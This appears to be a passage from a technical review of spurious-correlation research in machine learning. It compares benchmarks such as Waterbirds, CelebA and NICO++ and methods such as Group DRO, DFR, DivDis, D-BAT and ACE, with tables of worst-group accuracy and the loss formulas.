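If a designer instead wants to classify the same photographs by gender, hair colour becomes the shortcut, since most blond people in the data are women and blond men are again the rare exception. A network that responds only to hair colour would be ideal for the original task. In the new task, if it labels blond people as women and everyone else as men, it gets every blond man and every non-blond woman wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The images and the correlation are the same in both tasks, so which feature counts as the shortcut depends on what the designer wants to classify.

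*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) trains classifiers to predict gender from a single feature of a picture, such as its colour or the objects in it, and counts the feature as spurious if accuracy is above the 50% expected by chance. On COCO-gender, one of its four datasets, the most predictive feature gave 76% accuracy. Hair colour in CelebA would also count as spurious by this test. In the training set, 24.2% of women are blond and 98.0% of men are not, so guessing that blond people are women and everyone else is a man would be right 61.1% of the time on a sample with equally many men and women.

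*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which an attribute is spurious if it is correlated with the label but not causally related to it, and gives gender in CelebA as its example. But gender may well have a causal effect on hair colour, because social conventions influence who bleaches their hair. Gender might therefore not be spurious under a literal reading of the definition, although most designers of a hair-colour classifier would still want it to ignore gender. Sagawa and colleagues describe spurious correlations more loosely, as misleading heuristics that work for most training examples but not always. Their description fits both versions of the task, but only once someone has chosen the label.

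Even when the label stays the same, the better method depends on the purpose. Group DRO classifies 74 more blond men correctly than ERM, but its average accuracy is two points lower, or about 400 more errors over the whole test set. Someone tagging a photo archive who wants as few wrong tags as possible could reasonably prefer ERM and treat gender as useful evidence, while someone who wants the tags to work equally well for men and women would prefer Group DRO.

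### What the gender label leaves out

The "Male" attribute records how a labeller classified someone's appearance, with only two options. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* therefore warns that its findings do not address people's gender identities, non-binary identities or biological sex. It also notes that the documentation gives little information about who assigned the labels and how they handled ambiguous cases.

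The evidence on this label's accuracy is mixed. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) describes CelebA's gender and age labels as often incorrect. But "Male" was the most consistent of the forty attributes in the duplicate test, with 12 contradictory pairs out of 5,068. In a separate audit, Wu and colleagues judged 4.2% of the "male" labels wrong, and 0.2% of the others. Their annotators also worked from faces alone, so they could have agreed with a label that was wrong about the person's gender.

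Small errors in the gender label can change who is in the worst group. If 1% of the 7,715 "men" in the test set were really women, and a fifth of those were blond, about 16 of the 180 "blond men" would be women. If their hair labels were correct, they would not lower the ceiling on accuracy, but they would probably make the group easier for a network that relies on gender.

The two-way label matters more when researchers use CelebA to test fairness, as they often do. Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups someone has defined. Suppose 100 of the 9,767 "non-blond women" in the test set are non-binary and a classifier gets all of them wrong. That group's accuracy falls by only about one point, and the worst-group score probably doesn't change, because the blond men still have the lowest accuracy. The same could happen with race, for which CelebA has no label apart from "Pale Skin". *Comparing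 Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* concludes that many datasets designed for training face-analysis systems are not appropriate for evaluating bias.

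## Whether Waterbirds and CelebA favour the same methods

Waterbirds and CelebA mostly favour the same methods when the learner has group labels. In a large 2023 comparison, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer, came first on both. But it came second to last on NICO++, where the task is to recognise 60 kinds of object in six contexts such as grass, rock and water. Bell and colleagues noticed this reversal and examined eight established benchmarks and 22 methods to find out which benchmarks are valid tests of methods against spurious correlations.

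### The published rankings

The scores come from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, who trained over 10,000 models on twelve datasets. Bell and colleagues used the worst-group accuracies from the runs with known group labels. These are the scores for six of the methods:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 91.0% | 90.4% | 23.7% |
| LISA (trains on blends of two images) | 88.7% | 86.5% | 42.7% |
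| Reweighting (more weight for small groups) | 86.9% | 89.7% | 41.9% |
| MMD (makes internal features similar across groups) | 83.9% | 24.4% | 40.7% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 37.8% |
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 37.6% |

Bell and colleagues then calculated how strongly the scores on each pair of benchmarks correlate across methods. They call the correlation mild between Waterbirds and CelebA, and negative between Waterbirds and NICO++. For the 19 methods in the published tables, the correlations are 0.38 and −0.15.

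Each correlation depends heavily on one method. Without MMD, which did well on Waterbirds and terribly on CelebA, the first correlation rises to 0.70. Waterbirds and CelebA also share three of their top four methods. Without DFR, the second correlation changes from −0.15 to 0.18. With so few methods, neither value is clearly different from zero, so a good score on Waterbirds is almost no evidence of either a good or a bad score on NICO++.

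DFR probably had too little data on NICO++ to fit a classifier with 60 labels, which may explain its failure there. It fits the last layer on equally many images from each group, and NICO++ has 360 combinations of object and context, some with no training images. DFR's average accuracy on NICO++ was also poor, at 75.6% compared with 84.5% for ERM. When Yang and colleagues withheld the group labels, so that DFR could balance only the 60 classes, it rose from near the bottom to first on NICO++ with 38.0%, though its lead over ERM's 35.0% was smaller than the variation between runs.

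Waterbirds and CelebA differ more when group labels are missing. Sampling the classes equally raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% to 74.1%, the best result there, but on Waterbirds only from 69.1% to 70.0%. Equal sampling gives more weight to blond people, and so to blond men. On Waterbirds it gives more weight to waterbirds, but 95% of those are on water, so the background still predicts the class well.

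### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements. Their measurements come from new training runs, not from the published tables.

The first is that ERM must fail on some group. They train a network with ERM and take the standard deviation of its accuracy across the groups. If the network does about equally well on every group, there is no failure for a method to correct. Part of the motivation came from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best methods on seven datasets meant to test performance on new kinds of data.

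The problem seems to be common. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that ERM often performs best on such benchmarks because the test data do not shift the spurious correlation in a harmful way. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that a high overall score can also hide a failure when the test set pools very different examples. A benchmark could therefore seem to pass or fail the first requirement depending on how its test set is divided into groups.

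The second requirement is that different methods get different scores. Bell and colleagues measure this variation as the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. They acknowledge that a few outliers can inflate the standard deviation, and set no cut-off for it.

The third is convergent validity, a term from measurement theory. Two benchmarks should rank methods similarly if and only if they measure similar things. Checking this requires a measure of how similar two benchmarks are, so Bell and colleagues introduce a statistic called K.

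### How K works

K depends on how real networks behave, not only on how often the label and the spurious feature occur together. If the backgrounds in Waterbirds were pure noise, the "water" and "land" tags would still correlate with the birds, but no network could use them.

Bell and colleagues train the same network twice, once with ERM and once with a reweighted loss. In the reweighted version, an image in group g has weight N/N_g, where N is the size of the training set and N_g is the size of the group. On Waterbirds this gives each waterbird on land a weight of about 86 and each landbird on land a weight of about 1.4. They then compare the two networks on the worst test group:

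K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

X stands for the images in that group and Y for their correct labels, while M_RW and M_ERM are the reweighted and ERM networks. K is positive if the reweighted network gives the correct labels a higher probability than the ERM network does, which suggests that the spurious correlation was hurting the ERM network. K is near zero if reweighting makes no difference, and negative if reweighting lowers the probability of the correct labels.

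The published values are small enough that they are probably averages per image. If the logarithms are natural, K = 1.32 would mean the reweighted network gives the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability (for example, 75% instead of 20%), and K = 2.39 would mean about eleven times as much.

Bell and colleagues checked K by altering the data. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, K rose as they strengthened the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, K fell when they added noise to the backgrounds and rose when they added noise to the birds. Using Group DRO instead of reweighting gave nearly the same values of K, with a correlation of 0.97. K became unreliable when they randomly changed many of the group labels.

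K does not isolate the effect of the spurious correlation, because reweighting also helps any group that is simply rare. Blond men are under 1% of the CelebA training set, so some of CelebA's high K may come from their rarity rather than from the network using gender as a shortcut. Weakening the correlation lowered K on CelebA, but if this also made blond men less rare, the result doesn't separate the two explanations.

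### Which benchmarks pass

To test convergent validity, Bell and colleagues take one benchmark at a time and plot its correlation with each of the others against the difference in K. If the benchmark is valid, the correlation should fall as the difference grows. The last number in each row below is how steeply the correlation falls, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | K | ERM spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity | Verdict |
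|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | Meets all three |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | Meets all three |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | Meets all three |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | Fails the third |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | Fails all three |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | Fails the third |

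CelebA's K is 1.07 higher than Waterbirds'. With a slope of 0.41, CelebA's correlation with Waterbirds should be about 0.44 lower than that of a benchmark with the same K as Waterbirds. On this account, some disagreement between the two is normal, because the spurious correlation makes CelebA harder.

ImageNetBG gives the clearest result. It has nine broad object classes and tests whether networks rely on the background, but ERM did almost equally well on every class, and all the methods scored about the same.

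The verdict on MultiNLI is weaker. In this text benchmark, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither, and negation words such as "not" are the spurious feature. ERM clearly fails on some groups, and the methods get very different scores. The study's only other text benchmark is CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. A slope needs at least two comparisons, so MultiNLI's slope must include image benchmarks. Yet Bell and colleagues themselves say that K values are not comparable between the image network ResNet and the language model BERT. They also stress that they are criticising the use of MultiNLI for a purpose it was not designed for.

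Although CelebA meets the three requirements, Bell and colleagues firmly oppose using it as a benchmark because its binary gender label reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

### Two control datasets

Bell and colleagues built two datasets, Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants, to check their approach. They made Citybirds with the same program as Waterbirds and gave it the same group sizes. Only the backgrounds were meant to differ: Citybirds uses streets and city centres or farms and cultivated fields. As expected, its K matches that of Waterbirds.

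Animals vs. Plants also has the same group sizes, but the spurious feature is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier using a pretrained network's features could not tell the two regions apart better than chance. So the region correlates with the label as strongly as the background does in Waterbirds, but is practically useless as a shortcut. K is low, as expected.

But it is not zero, and ERM's accuracy still varies across the groups about half as much as on Waterbirds. This variation probably comes from unequal group sizes or some photographs being harder to classify. If so, part of the variation on Waterbirds could have the same causes, and a benchmark could meet the first requirement without having any usable spurious feature.

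### Why Waterbirds has two winners

Bell and colleagues name DFR as the best method on Waterbirds in their opening comparison, but LISA in their later results. The opening comparison uses published scores from Yang and colleagues, who chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set to show the best it could do. Bell and colleagues chose the settings for their own runs by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. In those runs, LISA came first on Waterbirds with 87.0%, and DFR came first on CelebA with 87.8%.

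The change of winner is of limited importance. DFR led LISA by only 2.3 points in the published results. In the new runs, reweighting was just 0.3 points behind LISA, which is less than the uncertainty from the limited number of test images. Group DRO scored 78.6% in the published comparison, more than ten points below the scores of over 90% it reached in the original Waterbirds experiments, so a method's rank depends a lot on who tuned it and how.

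*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that choosing settings becomes unreliable when the validation set has very few exceptions to the correlation. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did best in its comparison, and the most consistent of them adds altered images to the training data. The usual favourites, Group DRO and DFR, don't use such explanations, so their high rank may be partly due to validation sets with plenty of exceptions.

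### Choosing the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues recommend that someone with a new dataset calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best on that benchmark. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. They compared it with two simpler strategies: using the method with the best average over all benchmarks (Group DRO), or the one with the best average over only the valid benchmarks (sampling the groups equally).

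| New dataset | Closest benchmark | Recommended method | Its accuracy | Group DRO | Equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | Class-balanced loss | 87.41% | 87.22% | 85.37% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | Reweighting | 73.95% | 71.82% | 74.21% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | LISA | 88.52% | 89.46% | 88.16% |
| Coloured digits | Waterbirds | LISA | 71.09% | 70.83% | 70.99% |
| MetaShift | Coloured digits | LISA | 72.31% | 75.90% | 80.00% |
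| NICO++ | MetaShift | Equal sampling | 35.56% | 33.33% | 35.56% |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | Reweighting | 86.68% | 84.79% | 85.57% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | Focal loss | 59.25% | 58.65% | 58.81% |

Bell and colleagues count five successes out of eight, including the tie on NICO++. Averaged over the eight datasets, the recommended method beats Group DRO by about 0.3 points but does about 0.5 points worse than equal sampling. Most of that deficit comes from MetaShift, a set of photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, where the recommended method does 7.7 points worse.

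The advice also fails on Citybirds, which should be its easiest case because it is almost identical to Waterbirds and has the same K. The method that does best on Waterbirds does slightly worse than Group DRO on Citybirds. On this evidence, K is reasonable for ruling out unsuitable benchmarks, but not for picking a single method. Bell and colleagues offer a safer option by identifying four methods that do consistently well across benchmarks: equal sampling, reweighting, Group DRO and retraining the last layer on balanced data.

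### Agreement among benchmarks built alike

Waterbirds and Citybirds share their birds, group sizes and method of construction. Agreement between them, or among any number of datasets that differ only in their backgrounds, is good evidence that the measurements are consistent but weak evidence that a method will work on a different kind of problem.

CelebA is a somewhat better check than Waterbirds because its photographs are natural. But like Waterbirds, it has two labels, one named spurious feature with two values, and labelled exceptions in the training data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) puts Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of coloured digits in the same category. In all three, the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between training and test, which favours methods that use group labels. According to the paper, its conditions for success are likely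 to hold less well when the changes are subtle and involve many features at once.

Real photographs often contain several shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) criticises earlier methods for assuming only one, and introduces benchmarks to test whether correcting one shortcut makes a network rely more on another. *Spawrious* adds correlations between whole groups of classes and backgrounds, which earlier datasets lack. Two benchmarks with a single shortcut each could favour exactly the same methods, even if those methods fail on images with several shortcuts or on these group correlations.

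Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, is the closest thing to a practical test among the datasets Bell and colleagues use. Vision models do worse on images from non-Western regions. But Dollar Street has a low K, and the three strategies in the table differ by only 0.6 points on it. Bell and colleagues therefore question whether methods designed for spurious correlations help much with this kind of bias.

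Researchers have found similar problems in benchmarks for language models. *BenchBrowser* (2026) reports that sets of questions about the same skill can rank models in opposite orders, and suggests that two benchmarks both labelled "puzzle-solving" may test different kinds of puzzle. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent validity and for discriminant validity, which requires tests of different abilities to give different results.

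K is also of little use when the correlation is complete, because the training set has no exceptions to give more weight to. On a version of Waterbirds like this, reweighting could only balance the two remaining groups, so both networks would probably rely on the background. K would then be close to zero even if the ERM network got every exception in the test set wrong, and a value that low is usually taken to mean that the spurious correlation hardly matters.

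## Waterbirds and CelebA with the correlation made perfect

Lee and colleagues made the correlation between bird type and background complete in the Waterbirds training set by removing the 240 images of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. This left 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A classifier can label all 4,555 remaining images correctly using only the background or only the bird. Researchers mark such versions with the suffix CC, for complete correlation.

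The same edit changes CelebA much more than Waterbirds. Daniels and colleagues kept only blond women and dark-haired men in the labelled data. In the standard training set, the other two groups make up 73,016 of the 162,770 photographs (45%), nearly all of them non-blond women. Gender predicts hair colour only weakly in the full training set but perfectly in the photographs that remain. Lee and colleagues used other pairs of CelebA attributes, such as an open mouth and lipstick, so "CelebA-CC" refers to different tasks in the two papers.

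### Why reweighting stops working

Group DRO, Just Train Twice (JTT) and equal sampling all change how much each training image counts. Their objective is roughly a weighted sum over groups:

total loss = Σ_g w_g L_g(f)

Here L_g(f) is the loss of classifier f on group g, and w_g is that group's weight. On Waterbirds-CC, a confident background classifier and a confident bird classifier each have practically zero loss on both remaining groups, so their weighted totals are practically zero whatever the weights. Group DRO can only balance waterbirds against landbirds. JTT still finds images that its first network misclassified, but these are difficult photographs, and the background predicts their labels correctly too.

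Lee and colleagues therefore gave the learner unlabelled target data, using the original validation images without their labels. For Waterbirds, this meant about 1,200 photographs, half of which show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. These photographs are evidence that bird type and background can vary separately. The unlabelled data also makes candidate classifiers easier to compare, because Lee and colleagues can treat two classifiers as equivalent if they classify every unlabelled image the same way.

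Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis) trains one network with several classifiers, called heads, that share the same internal features. Every head has to fit the labelled data, and a penalty pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled images towards statistical independence. An optional second penalty keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to a preset one, since a head could otherwise satisfy the first penalty by giving every unlabelled image the same label. DivDis then uses a few labels from the target data to choose a head.

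### Results with two heads

This table gives worst-group accuracy on the modified tasks. Guessing at random would score 50%, or 33.3% on MultiNLI, which has three labels.

| Label and spurious feature | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird, background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA: mouth slightly open, lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA: attractive, smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
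| CelebA: wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA: heavy makeup, big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI: relation between sentences, negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

JTT scored 26.5% on Waterbirds-CC and 40.5% on the MultiNLI version. The table omits JTT because Lee and colleagues report two conflicting sets of CelebA scores for it. One row was apparently shifted by one column.

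ERM's 7.0% on Waterbirds-CC is close to what a pure background rule would score. With the 240 exceptions in the training set, ERM networks in other studies scored between 60% and 75%, so those few images had a large effect even without reweighting. Group DRO scored higher than ERM on Waterbirds-CC, at 47.1%, but its average accuracy was only 55.6%, which is near chance, so the network probably learned neither feature well.

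DivDis did worse than both other methods on wavy hair. ERM already scored 71.9% there, which suggests that wavy hair is easier to learn than high cheekbones. If so, a second classifier had little to add, and pushing the two heads to differ may have made both worse.

Having two classifiers and some labels to choose between them is not enough to produce the gains. Two networks trained separately on Waterbirds-CC had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, and choosing the better one with target labels gave only 36.0%, presumably because both had learned mostly the background.

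### How few labels are enough

By default, Lee and colleagues used labels for the 16 target images on which the two heads disagreed most, and kept the head that classified more of them correctly.

On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis with four extra labels also beat two methods that train on 128. One method adds the labels to the ERM training set, and the other, Deep Feature Reweighting, refits the last layer on them. This makes sense because DivDis uses the labels only to choose between two finished classifiers.

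Choosing images at random takes more labels, since a photograph that both heads classify correctly doesn't show which head is better. Suppose one head recognises birds perfectly and the other recognises backgrounds perfectly. If half the target images are conflicting, five random labels have a 97% chance of including at least one conflicting image. If only 1% are conflicting, a 95% chance takes 299 labels. In an experiment with images that each combine a handwritten digit and a vehicle, Lee and colleagues needed one label when they picked the image by disagreement and about 32 when they picked images at random.

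For imperfect heads, they derive a number of random labels that is enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

Δ is the difference in accuracy between the best head and the next best. With two heads and a 5% chance of error, m is about 55 for a difference of 40 points and about 877 for a difference of 10 points. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so a smaller m is usually enough.

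A person can sometimes choose the right head without any target labels. Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the parts of an image that each head responded to. On the digit and vehicle images, one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, so anyone who knew that the task was about vehicles could pick the right head from a single training image. This method still needs a person who knows the task's purpose, and it would be harder to use if the two features were in the same place, as with smiling and attractiveness.

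### Three losses on twenty photographs

DivDis is one of three similar methods. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed Diversity-By-disAgreement Training (D-BAT), and Daniels and colleagues later proposed ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. All three minimise

error on labelled data + weight × loss on unlabelled data

but they use different losses on the unlabelled data. The mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled images on which the features conflict, determines whether each loss favours the right classifiers.

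A set of twenty unlabelled photographs might show ten waterbirds and ten landbirds, with ten of the birds on water and ten on land. At a mix rate of 10%, nine waterbirds are on water, nine landbirds are on land, and the two conflicting images show one waterbird on land and one landbird on water. At 50%, there are five images of each of the four combinations. At 100%, all ten waterbirds are on land and all ten landbirds are on water. If one classifier always recognises the bird and the other always recognises the background, both with 99% confidence, they are the pair that training is supposed to find, so their loss should be as low as possible.

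DivDis penalises mutual information, which measures how much the answer of one classifier reveals about the answer of the other:

L_DivDis = Σ_{a,b} p(a,b) log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a,b) is the share of images to which the classifiers give labels a and b, while p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each classifier separately. For fully confident classifiers, balanced features and a mix rate of r, this becomes

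L_DivDis = log 2 + r log r + (1 − r) log(1 − r)

This is zero only at r = 0.5. At 10%, a waterbird is nearly always on water, so the background is easy to guess from the bird. At 100%, the background is just as easy to guess, because it is always the opposite one.

Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree about every image even though both use the same feature.

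D-BAT instead rewards disagreement on every unlabelled image. If p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to label y, the loss on one image is

L_D-BAT = −log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

The term in brackets is the probability that the two classifiers disagree. In the example, the loss is 0.02 on a conflicting photograph and 3.92 on any other, so the average over all twenty photographs is close to zero only if every one is conflicting.

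ACE rewards disagreement only on the images where it is already most likely. Its user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, which in the simplest version applies half to each direction of disagreement. With a bound of 10% and twenty photographs, that means one photograph per direction. Each training step works as follows:

1. For every unlabelled photograph, calculate the probability that the classifiers output "waterbird" and "land", and the probability that they output "landbird" and "water".
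2. For each of these two combinations, select the k photographs with the highest probability, where k is the number of photographs times the bound for that direction.
3. Treat the combination as the correct pair of labels for those photographs, and update both classifiers towards it.
4. Ignore all other unlabelled photographs in this step.

Written as a formula, the loss is

L_ACE = Σ_g (1/k_g) Σ_{i in top k_g} [ −log p₁(c₁ | xᵢ) − log p₂(c₂ | xᵢ) ]

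Here g is one of the two directions of disagreement, and c₁ and c₂ are the labels that go with it. Two networks usually differ slightly by chance at the start, and these steps turn those differences into confident disagreements.

The table shows each loss for the correct pair of classifiers, using natural logarithms.

| Loss | Mix rate 10% | Mix rate 50% | Mix rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
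| D-BAT | 3.53 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| ACE, bound 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ACE, bound 50% | 7.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The values of 0.02 and 0.04 would be zero if the classifiers were fully confident. ACE with a bound of 50% fails at a mix rate of 10% because it needs five waterbirds on land when there is only one. It fills the other four places with ordinary photographs and trains one of the classifiers to misclassify them.

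The other losses also favour wrong answers when the mix rate differs from what they assume. At a mix rate of 10%, the classifiers could reduce the DivDis loss to zero by also disagreeing about eight of the eighteen ordinary photographs. D-BAT's loss would be lowest if they disagreed about all eighteen. Training on the labelled data discourages this disagreement, because the ordinary photographs look like the training images, so the result depends on the weight of the loss on unlabelled data.

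Daniels and colleagues prove the general result for two concepts. The correct pair always minimises ACE's loss if the bound for each direction is no higher than the true rate, and it minimises D-BAT's loss only at a mix rate of 100%. For DivDis, the mix rate has to be the one at which the two concepts are statistically independent:

r* = q₁(0) q₂(1) + q₁(1) q₂(0)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the shares of each label under the two concepts. This gives 50% when the features are balanced, but not in general. In Daniels and colleagues' version of CelebA, for example, hair colour and gender are close to independent when the mix rate is 75%.

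### Why the right minimum is not enough

The correct pair of classifiers must minimise the loss, but this condition is not sufficient, because other pairs can have the same minimum. Daniels and colleagues point out that even ERM meets it. ERM ignores the unlabelled data, so two copies of the background classifier have the same lowest possible loss as the correct pair.

ACE with a low bound has a milder version of this problem. With a bound of 10% in the example, the classifiers only have to disagree confidently about one photograph in each direction. If the mix rate is 50%, a pair of classifiers could do that and still agree about the other eight conflicting photographs. A higher bound would rule out this pair, but it could exceed the true mix rate.

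Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, prove a stronger result about disagreement in general. For n unlabelled images, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that all fit the training data, where any two agree on at most half of the images and none is right on more than half. For example, if there are two images and the correct labels are (1, 1), three classifiers could answer (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). Each pair agrees on at most one image, and none gets both right.

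Disagreement finds useful classifiers only if the network tends to learn useful features. Daniels and colleagues hope that human concepts correspond to natural clusters in the data. By making the classifiers confident, ACE pushes the boundaries between labels into the gaps between clusters. Such clusters are plausible for birds and backgrounds, but less so for attractiveness, where there may be no gap.

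Pagliardini and colleagues describe another way to get disagreement without learning the intended feature. If target images are easy to tell apart from training images, for example because they come from a different camera, a classifier can keep its old rule on the training images and reverse it on the target images.

### Testing ACE at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and ERM on six completely correlated datasets. Three are synthetic (points on a plane, digits joined to clothing and digits joined to vehicles), and the others are versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They trained each method on each dataset at mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% with three random seeds, for a total of 90 runs per method. They scored both classifiers, so on Waterbirds, recognising the background counted as much as recognising the bird.

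The results mostly matched the theory. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and both got worse as the mix rate moved away from those values. ACE with a bound of 10% beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10%. With a bound of 50%, it beat them at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly at lower rates.

However, ACE with a bound of 10% also got worse as the mix rate rose, although the bound still held and the correct pair still minimised the loss. A loose bound may leave too many other solutions, which would explain this result. In practice the bound has to be valid and fairly close to the true mix rate, so using ACE still requires some knowledge of the target data.

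Daniels and colleagues tested a way to estimate the mix rate without target labels. They trained ACE with many different bounds and measured the loss on held-out data. In theory, this loss stays about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, and then it rises. The signal was very strong on the synthetic images and moderately strong on Waterbirds and CelebA. But they used the true mix rates and the test results to choose the cut-off for what counts as a rise, and they call this cut-off somewhat ad hoc. The method also takes many training runs.

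Daniels and colleagues also chose between two versions of ACE according to how the conflicting images were distributed. At a mix rate of 50%, non-blond women make up 49% of the target images in CelebA-CC and blond men only 1%, but a bound of 50% split evenly between the two directions would require 25% blond men. For the three realistic datasets, they therefore used a version that selects the most likely disagreements in either direction. They kept the even split for the synthetic datasets, and later found that each version did better on the datasets they had chosen it for. Someone with new unlabelled data would have to guess which version to use.

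The scores measure how well the methods produce candidate classifiers, but they also leave out the problem of choosing the intended one. Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to decide which classifier to score as the bird classifier and which as the background classifier. With only two classifiers, this uses very little information if one has clearly learned birds and the other backgrounds. If both have learned a mixture, picking the more favourable matching can raise the score a little.

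### Back to the original Waterbirds

Real training sets often contain a few exceptions, so Daniels and colleagues also trained on the unmodified Waterbirds data. This is harder for the background classifier, because the training labels describe the bird and are therefore wrong about the background in the 240 exceptions.

| Method | Average accuracy, bird | Average accuracy, background | Worst-group accuracy, bird |
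|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% ± 23.4 |
| ACE, bound 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% ± 2.3 |

ACE leads DivDis by only 3.2 points in worst-group accuracy, and the ranges overlap. Its lead in accuracy on backgrounds is clearer, at almost 18 points. When Daniels and colleagues trained the other classifier on real background labels, DivDis reached 92.4% on backgrounds and ACE 94.8%, so most of the gap came from DivDis's poorer handling of the exceptions.

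None of these worst-group scores is high for Waterbirds, where Group DRO and JTT reached 91.4% and 86.7% in their original studies. Those studies used group labels to choose settings, while Daniels and colleagues mostly used the loss on held-out labelled source images and unlabelled target images. Their comparison is fair when no target labels are available, but it doesn't show that ACE is better than older methods when there are some.

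The choice of settings probably hurt D-BAT most. Pagliardini and colleagues report an average accuracy of 88.7% for D-BAT on the original Waterbirds, compared with 60.2% here. They gave its disagreement loss a weight of 0.0001, chosen using labelled validation data, while Daniels and colleagues used 0.15. At that weight, the penalty for agreeing about ordinary photographs can easily outweigh the loss on the labelled data. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that small weights work better for D-BAT, but say there is no principled way to find the right weight without target labels.

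DivDis also did better in its creators' experiments. Lee and colleagues report that on the original Waterbirds, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% when tuned with group labels and 81.0% when tuned for average accuracy. JTT fell to 62.5% when tuned for average accuracy. But on the original CelebA hair-colour task, DivDis reached only 55.0% with either kind of tuning, while JTT reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels.

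Daniels and colleagues name two fundamental limitations of ACE. It is sensitive to the bound on the mix rate, and its classifiers can learn to disagree based on unrelated features. For the second problem, they suggest penalising differences between how the network represents training and target images. Aligned AI partly funded the study and employs two of its authors, and a patent on the method is pending. An independent comparison with carefully tuned versions of all three methods would therefore be useful.

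### The choice of unlabelled data

Benoit and colleagues studied DivDis and D-BAT two years before the ACE paper and reached a similar conclusion about the mix rate. They used Lee and colleagues' task with points on a plane. They assumed that ordinary training finds the horizontal boundary instead of the intended vertical one, and worked out which boundary a method would find next.

| Mix rate | D-BAT finds | DivDis finds |
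|---|---|---|
| 100% | The vertical boundary | A diagonal boundary |
| 50% | The horizontal boundary with its labels reversed | The vertical boundary |

At 50%, D-BAT's solution contradicts the labelled data, because disagreeing about every unlabelled point requires reversing the original classifier everywhere. Benoit and colleagues assumed fully confident classifiers, for which any agreement makes the loss infinite.

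The same pattern held for real images of digits joined to vehicles. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the mix rate moved away from each method's best value, and changing the loss weight or adding classifiers did not make up for the drop.

D-BAT can still work when the mix rate is poor. Pagliardini and colleagues paired digits with clothing at random in their unlabelled images, which gives a mix rate of about 50%. D-BAT still recognised the clothing with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for ERM. On digits and vehicles it reached 73.3%. Its accuracy fell to 58.0%, eight points above chance, when they replaced the vehicles in the unlabelled images with other things, such as frogs and cats.

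This dependence affects how to interpret DivDis's score of 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC. Lee and colleagues used the validation set as their unlabelled data. That set is evenly split, so birds and backgrounds are independent in it, which is the condition under which the DivDis loss is right. The images had no labels, but people who knew which correlation they wanted to break had chosen the proportions.

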